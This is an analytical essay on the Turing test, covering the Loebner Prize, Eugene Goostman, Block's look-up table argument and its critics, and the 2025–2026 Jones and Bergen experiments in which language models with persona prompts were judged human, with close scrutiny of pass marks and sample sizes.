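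Public contests began on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, put up the money, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett headed a committee that included Weizenbaum. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee, recalls in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the committee knew no program had any chance in an unrestricted test. It therefore limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges to use no "trickery or guile".

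The committee had planned for ten judges, six programs and four people, with conversations of about fifteen minutes. Then some rented computers failed, which left only two people, and the organisers cut the conversations to about seven minutes to suit the press. Each judge ranked the six programs and two people from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won $1,500. The judges also drew a line across their rankings to separate the supposed computers from the supposed people, but the committee wanted this only for information and it did not affect the prize.

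On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. But five of the ten judges classed the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, as human. Judges mistook the other five programs for people only three times in total, so they were wrong about a program in 8 of 60 cases. Three judges also mistook one of the people, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much. The *San Jose Mercury News* ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test.

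The rules helped produce this result. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of the witnesses were human. Once only two human witnesses remained, a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to call a program human to reach two. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, said this could have forced the mistake in only two cases.

Weintraub's choice of topic, "whimsical conversation", probably mattered more, because nonsense from the program fit the topic. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse". When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rule against trickery forbade this.

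Shieber did not think that better rules would have rescued the contest. A prize works, he argues, when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology. The prize that the industrialist Henry Kremer offered in 1959 for human-powered flight met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber then imagines a flying prize founded in 1492 and awarded every year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody has time to invent the aerofoil before the next contest, so the sensible plan is to build bigger springs. After twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in human flight. After the real contest in 1991, Epstein had similarly said that AI had made little progress since ELIZA. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, this time on the topic of men and women.

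Limiting the topic did not make the task much simpler. When a judge asked the Shakespeare enthusiast why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", she answered "His brooding", and the referees could not agree whether the question was about Shakespeare. Even talk about one subject can draw on almost anything a person knows, which is why Turing had chosen conversation. Because the contest restricted what judges could ask but left programmers free to use tricks, success in it was very weak evidence of thinking.

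Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without anyone taking steps to carry it out. The restrictions on topic ended in 1995. Loebner (2001) told the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that he had wanted to include robotics in the contest, but that the committee had refused. After the whole committee resigned, he required programs competing for the main prize to deal with sound and images, and met strong protest. Many AI researchers blamed Loebner for trivialising the Turing test, but he had come to think, as embodied critics do, that typed conversation was too narrow.

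### The critics of the 1990s

In 1995 Minsky publicly urged Loebner to revoke the prize and "spare us the horror of this obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". According to Salon (2003), he also offered cash to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. Minsky objected to the contest, but he had earlier praised Turing's paper.

In the same year, the AI researchers Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that the imitation game is a badly designed experiment because it tries to detect the absence of a difference. If the interrogator finds no difference, the machine may be intelligent, or the interrogator may have asked the wrong questions. To tell which, one would need to know the right questions, and the game was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

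This is a good argument against treating a pass as a criterion. It is a much weaker argument against using the game as a source of evidence, because medicine and engineering often rely on failures to find something. An engineer who finds no crack in a bridge has learned something, and has learned more if the inspection was thorough. Similarly, a pass is better evidence when a skilled interrogator has questioned the machine at length.

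Hayes and Ford also objected that the game can measure only complete success. Strictly speaking this is wrong, since a machine that fools 20 per cent of interrogators has done better than one that fools 10. But a programmer whose machine improves from very bad to bad may see no change in the score, because interrogators still spot it every time. The score gives little guidance to researchers who are far from the goal, as all of them were in 1995.

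Hayes and Ford also object to what the game rewards. A machine must hide any inhuman talents and constantly monitor the impression it makes, so its builders end up with "an artificial con artist". One Loebner winner mistyped words on purpose, then corrected them at human speed. Whitby makes a related point by comparing AI with aviation, where engineers gave up copying birds and succeeded by working out the principles of flight. Hayes and Ford use the same comparison, and doubt that any aircraft could pass a Turing test for flight.

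Hayes and Ford insist on taking Turing at his word, but they misreport his forecast. They write that Turing "simply says that we should try to make a machine" that succeeds in the game 70 per cent of the time. Turing predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. Hayes and Ford therefore turned a prediction into a target and applied the percentage to the machine's successes instead of the interrogators'. Since two careful readers made these mistakes, it is less surprising that contest organisers treated the forecast as a rule.

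Whitby was more generous to Turing. He argued that work aimed at the test had distracted AI researchers since about the time of ELIZA, but he blamed misreadings of the 1950 paper and the circumstances of the time. He thought Turing meant the game to show how much our attitudes determine whether we call a machine intelligent. He also predicted that machines would probably never succeed in the game.

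### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each held five typed conversations of five minutes, talking to a different program and a hidden person at the same time, with no restrictions on topic. One program, Eugene Goostman, which its programmers had been developing since 2001, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine. It convinced ten of the thirty judges that it was human.

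The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program had passed the test "for the very first time". The Engineer's *Artificial intelligence 'Eugene' passes Turing Test* said that a program passes if it is mistaken for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in a series of five-minute conversations. This rule restates Turing's forecast without its date and adds the word "passes". NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene* objected a few days later that Turing had never proposed the figure as the standard for passing.

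Goostman was not the first program to pass, even by the organisers' own rule. PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot had done better in 2011. Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 contest, had anticipated this objection, saying that a true Turing test does not set the topics beforehand. This is a fair reason to discount PC Therapist, but in giving it Warwick concedes that the percentage alone does not determine whether a program has passed.

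A judge who noticed Goostman's clumsy English or ignorance could put it down to the boy's age and first language. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, said that a boy of thirteen is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". PARRY's persona, a paranoid patient, had offered a similar excuse for its failings. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4", then suggested three and asked about his job.

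Nothing Turing wrote clearly rules out such a persona, since a 13-year-old boy is a human being and the machine may use tricks. But an unthinking program can pass more easily by posing as an ignorant foreign boy, so the choice of persona weakened the result as evidence.

NeuroBanter also used the contest to argue for an embodied view of intelligence, saying that no judge who had seen Goostman, or even a robot speaking its lines, would have taken it for a boy. That is true, but it shows only that the judges would have known it was a machine, and Turing hid the witnesses so that their appearance would not count against them. Goostman is also a poor example for the embodied critics, whose harder case is a machine that converses well. Its weaknesses were in conversation, and a typed question about camels was enough to expose them.

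### What one judge can change

Goostman had come close before. In June 2012 it won a contest at Bletchley Park, also with thirty judges and five-minute conversations, and the organisers reported that it had convinced 29 per cent of the judges. That isn't a whole number of judges out of thirty, so they must have counted in some other way. NeuroBanter gives the figure as 28 per cent. The 33 per cent Goostman reached in 2014 was higher by only about one judge in thirty, but that result was called a milestone in computing history.

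A difference this small could easily be luck. If Goostman had not improved at all and would fool 29 per cent of such judges in the long run, it would still fool ten or more out of thirty new judges about 36 per cent of the time. Over three contests of this size, it would have about a three in four chance of doing so at least once. The 2014 result is compatible with a wide range of long-run success rates, from roughly 19 to 51 per cent by a standard calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says that the contest gave no strong grounds for thinking that Goostman had fulfilled even Turing's forecast.

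Accounts of the event disagree on the exact rule. The Engineer gives the threshold as more than 30 per cent, while The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* gives it as at least 30 per cent. With thirty judges, nine wrong verdicts would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. A pass mark makes the answer to whether a machine thinks depend on a difference this small, though hardly anyone would think such a difference could settle the question.

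Experts immediately disputed the announcement. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports the objections of Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI there. But the pass mark remained in use, and a writer in The New York Review of Books, discussing recent language models, still calls fooling people at least 30 per cent of the time in five minutes the "authentic version" of the test.

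### Gonçalves's defence

Some critics now want to retire the test. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports on a meeting where one speaker said that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. Gonçalves replies that the usual criticisms largely derive from Weizenbaum's version of the test and don't address Turing's own.

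He contrasts Turing's question with Weizenbaum's. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to imitate human intelligence, and expected this to take about fifty years. Weizenbaum, who had published "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent" in 1962, built a simple program with prepared replies to see whether people would credit it with intelligence. On his account, the Loebner Prize attracted ELIZA's descendants, and Hayes and Ford then criticised Turing for what those programs did.

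As history, this argument is largely convincing. ELIZA's users were not interrogators in Turing's sense, and the rule against trickery would have made no sense to someone who wanted "no questions barred". The argument is less effective against Whitby, who had already said that Turing's readers were at fault.

Gonçalves goes further and claims that Turing excluded programs like ELIZA. He holds that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. His best evidence is the 1951 talk, in which Turing discussed speeding up a machine's education by choosing its experiences. Turing warned that choosing them so that the machine automatically took on a structure planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves also cites Turing's 1950 remark that a machine prepared by teaching would probably show human fallibility without special coaching.

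Turing clearly hoped that a learning machine would win, but neither passage makes learning a condition for entering the game. The warning is about passing off a planned design as the result of learning. The remark from 1950 describes an advantage of teaching, and it begins with "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game", which sounds much like engineering it to do well. Elsewhere in the same paper, Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, in a manner "calculated to confuse the interrogator".

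Even if Gonçalves is right about the rule, the interrogator sees only typed answers and cannot tell whether the witness learned to converse or is working through a list of prepared replies. Someone would have to inspect the machine or its history before the game began. Requiring that inspection would let Gonçalves defend the test against ELIZA, but passing would then no longer be enough to settle whether a machine thinks. It would be evidence to weigh along with other things.

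He also defends Turing against the charge of underestimating how easily people are fooled, by pointing out that Turing described the ELIZA effect in 1948. Turing still chose average interrogators. Gonçalves suggests two reasons: experts tend to explain intelligence away once they know how a machine works, and a change in ordinary people's reactions would mark a change in society. These are good reasons for using average interrogators to find out when people will accept thinking machines, but not to find out whether the machines think. Goostman's judges knew that they were looking for programs, and a third of them still took it for a boy.

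Of Hayes and Ford's objections, the one about failing to detect a difference depends least on Weizenbaum, since it applies to any machine and any interrogator. Gonçalves answers that they were wrong to treat a thought experiment as the design for a practical one. But he also says that machines now pass the test, and that this has taught us that a machine can master language from patterns of use. Once machines pass in practice, the interrogators' time, skill and error rate matter again.

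## A machine that looks up every answer

Programs like Eugene Goostman gave themselves away because their prepared replies ran out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that would not run out, because it stores something sensible to say after anything an interrogator could type in an hour. All it does is look up the next line. According to Block, it "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any imitation game of an hour or less.

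Block was attacking a view about what intelligence is. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He first made that view as hard to refute as he could. Judges can be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or prejudiced against a machine's style, so he took the judge out of the definition. He supposed that someone could say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning intelligence. He also required only a capacity, so that a paralysed person, or a clever one pretending not to be, would still count as intelligent. The resulting view was that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be".

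The usual counterexamples to behaviourism don't work against the claim that this capacity is enough for intelligence. A good actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could fake it perfectly on every topic. Block offered his machine as an example of something that could do this without being intelligent.

### How the table works

Suppose the interrogator has two turns and can type only three things: "Hello", "Do you like rain?" and "What did I just say?" Part of the table might look like this:

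| What the interrogator has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| "Hello" | "Hello, dear." |
| "Do you like rain?" | "My garden does." |
| "Hello", then "What did I just say?" | "You said hello." |
| "Do you like rain?", then "What did I just say?" | "You asked whether I like rain." |
| "Do you like rain?", then the same again | "You've just asked me that." |

The machine only matches the remarks so far against the left-hand column, though its last three replies make it look as if it has followed the conversation. The programmers wrote a separate reply for every possible history. In Block's story, they write whatever his Aunt Bertha might say.

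The first turn needs 3 replies and the second needs 9, for a total of 12. A third turn adds 27, and ten turns need 88,572 in all. If the interrogator can choose among *b* remarks at every turn, turn *n* alone needs *bⁿ* replies. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table would have to store timings too, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

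### The size of a five-minute table

Block guessed that the two sides would exchange about 100 sentences of some twenty words each in an hour's test. At that rate, five minutes allows about eight sentences, four of them from the interrogator. The number of replies the machine needs for the fourth turn is the number of things the interrogator might type in one turn, raised to the fourth power.

| What the interrogator may type in one turn | Possibilities | Replies for the fourth turn |
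|---|---|---|
| A twenty-word sentence that makes sense | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶⁰ |
| Any grammatical twenty-word sentence | 10³⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |
| Up to 500 characters, mostly in common words | 3 × 10³⁶⁷ | about 10¹⁴⁷⁰ |

Block took the figure of 10³⁰ from the psychologist George Miller and admitted his own figure of 10¹⁵ was utterly arbitrary. The number in the last row is McDermott's.

English carries about five bits of information per word, so a twenty-word reply takes about 100 bits. On Block's figure, the table then needs about 10⁶² bits. Storing one bit per atom would use up roughly a hundred thousand Suns, which is absurd but not obviously physically impossible. However, an interrogator can also type grammatical nonsense, and the machine must have a reply ready for that too. On Miller's figure, the table needs 10¹²² bits. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) uses results from quantum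 gravity to estimate that the whole observable universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits. On McDermott's count, the replies to the interrogator's opening remark alone would far exceed that capacity.

### What a merely possible machine refutes

Block's argument does not require that anyone could build the machine. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so a single possible counterexample refutes it, however large the machine would have to be. He compares this to a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, which one could reject without having a better definition.

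The argument therefore refutes the claim that thinking just is the ability to pass the test, and also the weaker claim that in every possible case, whatever passes thinks. It does not refute the claim that a pass is evidence of thinking, or the claim that every machine that ever actually passes will be one that thinks. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who hold that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks. This is a fair defence of Turing, but it means that a pass is enough only because of facts about which machines engineers can build, and those facts change.

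Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, though machines don't have to work as people do. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and enjoy human films but whose minds process information quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out looking up answers in a table but doesn't say which other ways of producing conversation are good enough. He writes that the table lacks "richness", which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, and that he wishes he could say more.

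The objection still applies if the test includes physical action, as some critics want. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many stimuli, so programmers could in principle write a table for an hour of its life, including all its movements. Thompson's enactive requirement avoids the objection because it concerns how a system maintains itself, not what it does in a test.

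### Is the table really unintelligent?

McDermott thinks that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it too quickly. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results. If they did this to the model automatically and thoroughly enough, they would end up with Block's table, without a team of writers composing the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant this optimised version whatever mental states we grant the original program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says it is not obvious that the table has no intelligence, since it does at least process information.

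But the optimisation changes when the work happens. A reader who looks up a value in a book of logarithms does none of the arithmetic that went into computing it. Similarly, if the model of a mind thinks, it does so while filling in the table, before the interrogator has typed a word. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which carries the question to someone who thinks about it. Nothing the interrogator types reaches whoever worked out the table's replies, so Block seems right about the pure table.

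Block's argument is weaker when he suggests that a hybrid, with a few stored trees and some of ELIZA's tricks, might be small enough to build and still do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. McDermott replies with the example of an interrogator who types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, for Fred, for Michio and for every other name. A programmer can merge these branches by having the machine store the name and insert it later, but then the machine has a simple memory. After enough such changes, the result is an AI program rather than a table with some tricks added, and Block's argument gives no reason to think it unintelligent.

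### Dennett's quick probe

At a conference in 1978, Dennett replied to an early version of Block's paper by proposing that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, a definition that would exclude the table. Block answered that this is a condition on the machine's inner workings, and that Dennett had therefore conceded the main point. He also asked whether a system must avoid the explosion altogether, in which case people may not qualify, or only postpone it for long enough, in which case some variant of the table might.

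In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", Dennett defended the imitation game as a quick probe and compared it to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that has all four will almost certainly have much else, though greatness does not consist in these four things. Unrestricted conversation is a similar probe because it can turn to any subject. No machine can store all the answers, so one that can handle a few minutes of skilled questioning could almost certainly do many other intelligent things. Dennett thought the test was strong enough, and Shieber quotes him defying "anyone to improve upon it".

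This is a good argument for treating a pass as strong evidence, but it doesn't justify going back to a pass-fail line. Dennett saw that a small town could pass his test for a great city by hiring some musicians and athletes and renting a Rembrandt. Towns have no reason to do that, but programmers do have a reason to look for shortcuts to passing the Turing test, especially when there is a prize. Dennett could fairly say that the contests so far had been too restricted or the judges too unskilled. Still, the size of the table rules out only one kind of unthinking machine, and it doesn't show how often the other kinds would pass.

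### Moor's inductive evidence

James Moor had proposed in 1976 that passing the test is good inductive evidence of thinking, which makes the test a rule of thumb. His later example of new evidence outweighing a pass, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a machine that turns out to have been remotely controlled by a person. Block's table can be treated the same way. Anyone who opened the machine and found the table should withdraw their verdict that it thinks. Moor can therefore accept everything Block says about the table and still use the test.

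The philosopher Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a computer's passing the test is better explained by its following a computational procedure than by its thinking. Moor answered that thinking is at least as good an explanation. The two explanations may not compete, since a machine might think by following a procedure. Looking up the replies does compete with thinking, and Shieber doubts that anyone could rank those two explanations without begging the question. But his own figures help to rank them, because if a table big enough for the conversation would not fit in the universe, looking up the replies is a very bad explanation of the machine's success.

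Block's argument does not defeat Moor's reading, because Moor treats the test as evidence and not as a pass-fail line. Treating the test as evidence does not determine how long or how hard it has to be.

### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber wanted something closer to a criterion, and borrowed the interactive proof from computer science. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover questions chosen partly at random, and becomes convinced of a claim with a small chance of error that can be calculated.

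In his example the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one network, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks which of the two it came from. A prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly if the networks are different, but if they are the same it can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

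Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. Say that a machine has a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, including those that nobody ever tries. An interrogator draws *k* conversations at random, and the machine does well in more than three quarters of them. A machine without the general capacity would do this with a probability below *e*^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in 140 million for 300. (Shieber gives a still smaller chance for 300, but it does not follow from his formula.)

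He then turns to storage. A machine that has memorised its replies can cover half of all possible conversations only if its store grows exponentially with their length. No machine is larger than the universe, so beyond a certain length, memorising can't work. To be safe, Shieber allows the universe 10²⁰⁰ bits, far more than the 10¹²⁰ he thinks realistic:

log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits

At about one bit per character, this is 130 to 140 words. Shieber concludes that less than a minute of speech would expose a machine that memorises its replies. Turing's interrogator types instead, and at 40 words a minute would need three or four minutes. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would expose the machine. A machine that passes longer tests must therefore compress, working out its replies from something much smaller than a list of them.

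This is the best answer to Block, though the error rates assume that interrogators choose at random from all possible conversations. Real interrogators say hello and ask about the weather, and a machine with good replies to common questions may do well against them without any general capacity. A skilled interrogator can make the test harder than random choice would by following up weak answers, but then Shieber's formula no longer gives the chance of error.

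Shieber describes a six-line program that can pass two tests at once. It sends everything the first interrogator types to the second, and everything the second types to the first. Each interrogator is therefore talking to a person, and the program needs almost no storage. Block gives a similar example, which he was told is true, of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The interrogator has to know how the test was set up to rule out such a relay, because the typed answers won't reveal it. Similarly, Shieber says that a transcript proves nothing to someone who only reads it, because the reader can't tell whether the questions were arranged beforehand.

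Shieber's argument also assumes that a machine is intelligent if it has the general capacity and has not memorised its replies, which he does not try to prove. He claims only to have answered Block, and allows that some other argument might show that passing is not enough. His tiny error rates are therefore the chance that the machine lacks the capacity, not the chance that it does not think. *Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to the 1950 paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went through. Shieber improves the test in this respect, but there is still no rule that a machine that passes thinks, as there is in basketball that a ball through the hoop scores.

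### Maudlin and the language models

In February 2026 the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the look-up table against a commentary in *Nature* which argued that current AI systems have general intelligence. The commentary started from the premise that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Writing below the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Maudlin objected that a large enough table could do any task done through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent.

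Maudlin also defended treating people and machines differently. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit. Similarly, he argues, it is not prejudice to take into account that a computer did not grow up or go to school. When another commenter asked whether any performance could by itself show intelligence, he said no.

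Maudlin is right that the table refutes the definition, and that the origin of a performance is relevant evidence. But he also says language models prove that "an unintelligent system" can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table shows that a system could give good answers without being intelligent, but not that any existing machine does. Maudlin also calls the size of the table irrelevant. That is true for a question about a definition, but size matters a great deal when the question is which explanation of the answers is best, as he says it is for actual machines.

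A language model is not Block's table. A model made up of a trillion 16-bit numbers takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's calculation, a store of that size could hold replies to everything an interrogator might type only up to about 44 characters, or nine words. A model that can keep up a sensible conversation on any subject for longer than that must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. A table could in principle match the model reply for reply, but Block thinks a table could also match a person for an hour, so this does not count against the model in particular.

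The comparison is stronger when it comes to echoes. Block says a performance is misleading to the degree that it merely echoes the intelligence of another system, and language models learn from text that people wrote. When a model gives the standard answer to a common question, it may be doing little more than repeating someone. This is harder to believe when the question is new and the answer is good. Block himself did not think echoing was the basic problem. He says a table that arose by cosmic accident would echo nobody and be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be so elementary.

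The question then is whether a language model's processing is rich enough, and Block never said how rich it must be. Compression is not sufficient, since ELIZA was tiny and understood nothing. But ELIZA could not withstand questioning, and the table can do so only by being impossibly large. A language model that withstands questioning without being impossibly large differs from both, so someone who denies that it thinks needs a different argument from Block's.

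## GPT-4.5 and the three-party experiments of 2025 and 2026

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a version of Turing's game with several language models. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that two had passed. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added an experiment with longer conversations.

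Some earlier tests of language models, like Turing's 1952 version with a jury, used a single witness, so interrogators had no second one for comparison. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one such test, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the witness was a model, players recognised it as a machine only 60 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen went back to two witnesses, a format in which interrogators had spotted older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

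### Two chat windows

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes, or sooner if they had decided, the interrogator said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. Nobody told them whether they were right. A typical conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator might ask roughly four questions. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis.

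The programs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen tried two sets of instructions on GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. In the short version, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as the rules and recent news. In the long version, called a persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this character after trying five prompts on seven models. GPT-4o got only the short version. All the programs paused before replying, for longer when the messages were longer.

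With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games, and LLaMa in 56 per cent. Without that prompt, they chose GPT-4.5 in 36 per cent and LLaMa in 38 per cent. They chose ELIZA in 23 per cent and GPT-4o in 21 per cent.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new people from Prolific and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent.

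The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa's win rate was nine points lower than the 65 per cent it had reached in five-minute games on Prolific, though in samples of this size the drop could be luck. GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-4.5 had, but that may be because it is a different model, not because the conversations were longer. Even with fifteen minutes, interrogators did no better than chance against either model. Newer models have come out since GPT-5, so these figures do not show the best that language models can do now.

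### Three pass marks

Whether the models passed depends on the pass mark. The organisers of the 2014 contest that Eugene Goostman won would have passed any program that fooled interrogators 30 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen mainly require that interrogators do no better than chance, which in practice means that the program's share of wins is not significantly below 50 per cent. They also tried a stricter mark of significantly above 50 per cent, though they know of nobody who has demanded that much. A result is conventionally called significant if guessing alone would produce one at least as extreme less than one time in twenty.

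Here are all three marks applied to the five-minute games:

| Program | Interrogators | Games won | At least 30% | Not significantly below 50% | Significantly above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | Prolific | 111 of 147 (76%) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-4.5, persona | Students | 74 of 107 (69%) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa, persona | Prolific | 90 of 139 (65%) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
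| LLaMa, persona | Students | 49 of 108 (45%) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LLaMa, no persona | Prolific | 33 of 70 (47%) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LLaMa, no persona | Students | 14 of 53 (26%) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | Prolific | 32 of 76 (42%) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | Students | 18 of 65 (28%) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| ELIZA | Prolific | 20 of 73 (27%) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
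| ELIZA | Students | 11 of 60 (18%) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o, no persona | Prolific | 18 of 71 (25%) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o, no persona | Students | 9 of 54 (17%) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Three results fail by the strictest mark but pass by both of the others: LLaMa with the persona in the student group, and both models without the persona in the Prolific group. Only GPT-4.5 with the persona passes by every mark in both groups.

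The result depends as much on the interrogators as on the mark. By either of the lower marks, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa can pass without a persona when the interrogators are Prolific workers, but not when they are students. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The claim that GPT-4.5 passes without a persona is therefore true or false only for a specified group of interrogators.

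The two lower marks give the same result in every row, but only because Jones and Bergen analysed the two groups separately. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 50 of 141 games, or about 35 per cent. That is above 30 per cent but significantly below half, so it passes by one mark and fails by the other.

The 30 per cent mark that made headlines in 2014 is also low enough that ELIZA, a 1960s program that nobody thinks is intelligent, nearly met it. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games on Prolific, two wins short of the mark.

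Turing's original question takes its pass mark from a game between a man and a woman. Jones and Bergen did not run that game, so none of these marks is the one in his question.

### Failing to find a difference

By Jones and Bergen's main criterion, a program passes if its win rate is not significantly below what guessing would produce. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games. If the interrogators had only been guessing, it would have done that badly or worse about one time in ten, which is not rare enough to be significant, so it passes. If it had won 64 of 152 games, the same share, it would have failed, because guessing would produce a result that low only about three times in a hundred. GPT-4.5 therefore passes partly because it played so few games, and an experimenter who wanted a machine to pass could stop early.

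Careless interrogators would help a machine too. If they all answered at random, every program would win about half its games and pass. Hayes and Ford complained of this weakness in 1995, and Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to address it. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, and did significantly better than chance in both groups. They were therefore paying some attention, and the experiment let them notice at least one difference between a person and a machine.

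This is a good answer to the worry about random guessing, but ELIZA is an easy case. Bathroom scales that can tell a cat from a large dog may still be useless for weighing a letter. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games against the students, and that is compatible with a long-run share of anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, students can spot LLaMa nearly two times in three. (Jones and Bergen put the chance of so low a score from guessing at 8 per cent. The test statistic they report corresponds to about 17 per cent, but the verdict is the same either way.)

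The standard remedy is for experimenters to decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter, say five percentage points either side of 50%, and then run enough games to show that the true share of wins lies inside that band. Even a program that won exactly half its games would need to play about 270 to show this, and no program played more than 151 in any one of the three experiments.

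Small samples are an even bigger problem for *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a Turing test held in Finland. Judges could say they were undecided. The score was the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of games, so zero means chance. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. But of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, for a score of 0.03, and the model passed by the criterion they had registered beforehand. Even if the long-run score were 0.2, with about three correct verdicts for every two wrong ones, so few games would produce a result this low roughly one time in six.

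This problem does not apply to GPT-4.5 with the persona, since Jones and Bergen did find a difference there, with interrogators judging it to be the human 73 per cent of the time. But that is an odd success for a machine that is supposed to be indistinguishable from a person. The interrogators could evidently tell the two witnesses apart, but usually misidentified which was human. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer almost three times in four.

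Jones and Bergen concede that in one sense the model failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people differ in how human they seem, so if two people played each other, the more convincing one might also win most of the time. This is a fair reply, but it means that the score depends on the interrogator's idea of what a person is like, which can change. The interrogators never found out whether they had chosen correctly. If they had, they might have learned within a few rounds to distrust the model's persona of a shy teenager who used a lot of slang.

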